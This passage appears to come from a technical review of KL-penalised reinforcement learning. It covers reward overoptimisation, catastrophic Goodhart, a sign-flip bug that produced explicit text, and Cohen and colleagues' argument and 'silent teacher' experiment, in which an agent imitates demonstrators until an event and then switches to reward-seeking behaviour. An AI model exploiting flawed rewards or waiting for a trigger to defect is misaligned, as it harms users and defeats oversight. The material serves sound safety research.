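Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share s of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With a budget of K nats, no policy can improve on the average reward by more than

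σ·√(2·min[K, ln(1 + 2sM)]).

The first limit, K, gives the same square-root curve as before. The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data provide no basis for choosing among the rest. The best of N normally distributed rewards is only about σ·√(2·ln N) above average, so the benefit of more data grows slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats and, if sM starts at 10,000, raise the largest possible improvement by about 11%.

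The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n achieved with each. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a line in M. But a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). The results are good evidence that the benefits of more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

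The theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it then falls, because the limit is flat beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, which they list as future work.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and flawed objective causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. This supports stopping short of the optimum, but designers still need a way to decide where to stop.

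### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit some flawed rewards while barely diverging from the reference policy. The paper writes the proxy reward as an output's true value plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extremely high values are rare but not negligible.

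Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before increases the average reward by at least about 10. The table compares KL(π‖π0) for this change with its value for the same change when the original probability is e^(−t), a light tail.

| Level t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
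|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward at any positive divergence from the reference policy, however small. As the divergence shrinks, the policy can keep the same average reward by producing high-reward outputs less often but with more extreme rewards. If those extreme rewards come from errors and the true value has a light tail, the average true value stays close to its level under the reference policy.

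Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A controller that holds the divergence at a set value wouldn't prevent it. They expect training with a fixed divergence budget to tend to make reward hacking more extreme, and it might lower the quality of ordinary answers to do so. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and RL may not find them.

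If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, reducing β raises the average true value of the optimal policy without limit. Independence is a strong condition, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average for answers of every quality, but makes errors only on mediocre ones. Selecting for very high proxy scores then yields mediocre answers with large favourable errors instead of excellent answers, which the proxy scores accurately.

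To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. For random tokens, it was less clear whether the larger reward model's scores were light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference policy and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was a very poor exploit. A more powerful search might find better exploits.

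If current reward models have light-tailed errors, catastrophic Goodhart can't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors and quality are related, so features that inflate the proxy reward also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and a reward of 1 or 0 from an answer checker has none. But a cap can introduce a new error when the outcomes themselves are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. An agent that trades shares would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

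### A reversed sign

The reward can also be wrong because of a simple coding error. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive text, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model learned to write negative text, while the penalty still kept its text close to natural language.

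Two sign reversals probably cancelled out in the KL term. Negating the whole training reward, r − β·KL, would give −r + β·KL, which rewards both bad text and divergence. Reversing the penalty term again would give −r − β·KL, which still rewards bad text but penalises divergence as intended.

The human judges were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, but the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving the judges a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

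Without the penalty, the bug would probably have led to gibberish, which is useless but mostly harmless. The penalty kept the output fluent, which made it more harmful. The usual limit on divergence was too loose to prevent this. At 10 nats, the target for the sentiment task, a policy can do something every time that the original model did once in 22,000 attempts. Fluent output is therefore evidence that the policy has stayed near its reference, but not that the reward is correct.

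### Penalising the states a policy visits

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions and may barely reflect where those actions lead. Suppose a delivery robot's reference policy turns left at each of two junctions 1% of the time. Turning left is a short detour at the first junction, but at the second it takes the robot out of the building for most of the day. The penalty for always turning left is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at either junction.

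Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective for this kind of reason, and proposed penalising changes in *state occupancy*, the share of time a policy spends in each state. If the detour takes up 2% of the robot's day and the trip outside 90%, the divergence in state occupancy is about 0.07 nats for always taking the detour and 3.9 nats for always going outside.

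Measuring the change in state occupancy tracks harm better when harm depends on where the agent ends up. It makes less difference for a language model that only writes an answer, because the state is the text so far and two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same text. It also doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that their results still apply when designers measure the change in state occupancy with a KL divergence.

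### A reference policy that permits too much

The reference policy is usually an imitation of people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitation doesn't keep a policy close to the people it imitates.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a fine-tuned policy can be close to the reference policy, and the demonstrators close to it too, while the fine-tuned policy is far from the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never threaten a user, but the reference policy does so 1% of the time because its training data couldn't rule this out. If the fine-tuned policy also makes threats 1% of the time, KL(π‖π0) can be zero, and KL(demonstrators‖π0) is only about 0.01 nats. But KL(π‖demonstrators) is infinite, because the fine-tuned policy does something the demonstrators never do.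 Imitation learning makes KL(demonstrators‖π0) small, which does not ensure that KL(π‖demonstrators), the divergence that matters for safety, is small.

In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator often gives some probability to actions the demonstrators would never take, because it can't predict what they would do and has to spread probability over many actions. RL can then make those actions common.

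To show how easily this can happen, Cohen and colleagues analyse *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations get more weight. One program might predict the demonstrators well. A second program could make identical predictions until a certain event first happens, and then predict whatever actions earn nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so no amount of that data can reduce the second program's weight relative to the first.

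If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, programs of the second kind keep at least 2^(−20) of the total weight, or about one part in a million. Switching to the new behaviour after the event therefore adds at most 20·ln 2, or about 14 nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the reference policy. This bound stays the same however long the new behaviour continues, and the agent can save its KL budget for the switch by imitating the demonstrators until the event occurs.

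More training data help very little. As data accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't happened becomes more complex, which makes switching harder. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

These results describe an ideal predictor that no computer can run. They imply danger only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour and the agent can find that behaviour. The budget in the theorem also covers everything the agent does after the event, whereas a language model's penalty usually resets with each answer. Real networks may assign probabilities quite differently from Solomonoff induction, so the argument needs experimental support.

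### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without instruction training. In each 256-token conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an RL agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy.

A penalty with a fixed β was hard to tune because it either kept the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore built the limit into the network, which tracked how many nats the agent had left for the conversation. They trained agents with total budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

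The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent made this pattern stable and switched from double to single line spacing, so that more replies would fit into the conversation. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded but still used almost the whole budget trying.

Most of the cost came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself expected another, so continuing the silence cost very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less:

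| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as their argument predicts. But they didn't measure how common such conversations are in Mixtral's training data, so the one-in-22,000 bound remains a plausible guess.

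The experiment is good evidence that an agent can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small, mostly one-off divergence from it. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal plans are simple, because silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns. The agents also had no unprecedented event to wait for. The researchers used only a few training runs, and left out one 10-nat agent because it earned much less reward than the others.

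The same experiment shows why designers should look at the total divergence of a conversation and not only at the average per token. When the researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence fixed, the average per token halved, but empty replies were about equally frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The agent had already used the divergence needed to change its pattern, so a longer conversation gave it more time to benefit from the change. Over 512 tokens, even a strict-sounding average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats.

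Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL with a limit on total variation. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward can become more likely, even if the reference policy copies the demonstrators perfectly. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let a policy give 10% probability to something the demonstrators never do. Any finite KL limit would prevent this if the reference policy were perfect.

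### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed solution changes the reference policy to a *pessimistic* imitator. A normal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the explanations it considers possible. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the most credible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

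Suppose two explanations remain credible. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If both explanations were equally credible, a simple average would give the third action a probability of 0.05, which is more than enough for RL to exploit.

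If the set contains the true explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. The divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the demonstrators:

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrators).

Any limit on the first therefore also limits the second, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. If the set is inclusive enough, the true explanation stays in it with high probability, provided that the imitator considered that explanation at all. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

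No one knows how to build this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also needs people who can answer requests, and it would prevent an agent from discovering useful strategies very unlike anything people do.

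### A reference policy that is too certain

A reference policy can also leave too little probability on unfamiliar actions. Robot policies often choose each movement from a normal distribution whose average and spread depend on the state. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that very small spreads led to unstable training in its tests. It also shows that behavioural cloning can produce such spreads by itself.

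The recorded demonstrations don't constrain how uncertain the cloned network is in other states. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the cloned policy's spread over actions was fairly small along the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them, so the policy was most confident where it had the least data.

The KL penalty turns this false confidence into a strong force. If μ0 and σ0 are the cloned policy's average movement and spread, the penalty's pull on a movement a is proportional to

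(a − μ0)/σ0².

For a movement 0.5 away from the average, the distance divided by σ0² is 2 when the spread σ0 is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.05. The penalty also grows with 1/σ0² when the two averages differ. An agent that strays from the demonstrations is therefore under very strong pressure to copy movements that may be little better than guesses.

The researchers replaced the neural network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. When the new state is close to the recorded ones, the model predicts similar movements with a small spread. The spread grows as the state gets further away, which weakens the penalty and gives the agent more freedom to explore.

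The method learned faster and performed better than all of the alternatives on three simulated walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, and matched or beat them on two tasks for a simulated hand, with 25 each. On the hand task of opening a door, it succeeded in 90% of attempts after 100,000 steps of practice, while AWAC, a leading method at the time, needed four times as many steps. On one of the running tasks, a single demonstration worked as well as all 15.

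In a further experiment to isolate the reason for the improvement, the researchers gave several reference policies the same average movements, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only how they calculated the spread. With the Gaussian process's spread, the agent's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With spreads from neural networks, including groups of networks designed to estimate uncertainty, it never exceeded 20% and later fell. All of the neural-network spreads had a minimum above zero, but this wasn't enough, because the spread also had to be larger in unfamiliar states.

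The remedy becomes slower as the data grow. On one running task, each round of training took 12 seconds without the remedy, 16 seconds with it on 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds with it on 15,000. This slowdown is manageable for a few demonstrations, but it would make the method hard to apply to a language model's training data.

This remedy is nearly the opposite of the pessimistic imitator. The Gaussian process loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states so that the agent can try new actions, while Cohen and colleagues want the agent to stop and ask for help there. The difference makes sense given what each approach assumes about the reward. In the robot simulations, the reward correctly identified success and failed attempts did no harm, so the extra freedom let the agent improve on its demonstrations. If the reward is flawed and mistakes are harmful, the same freedom lets the agent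 exploit the reward in states where nobody has shown it what to avoid.
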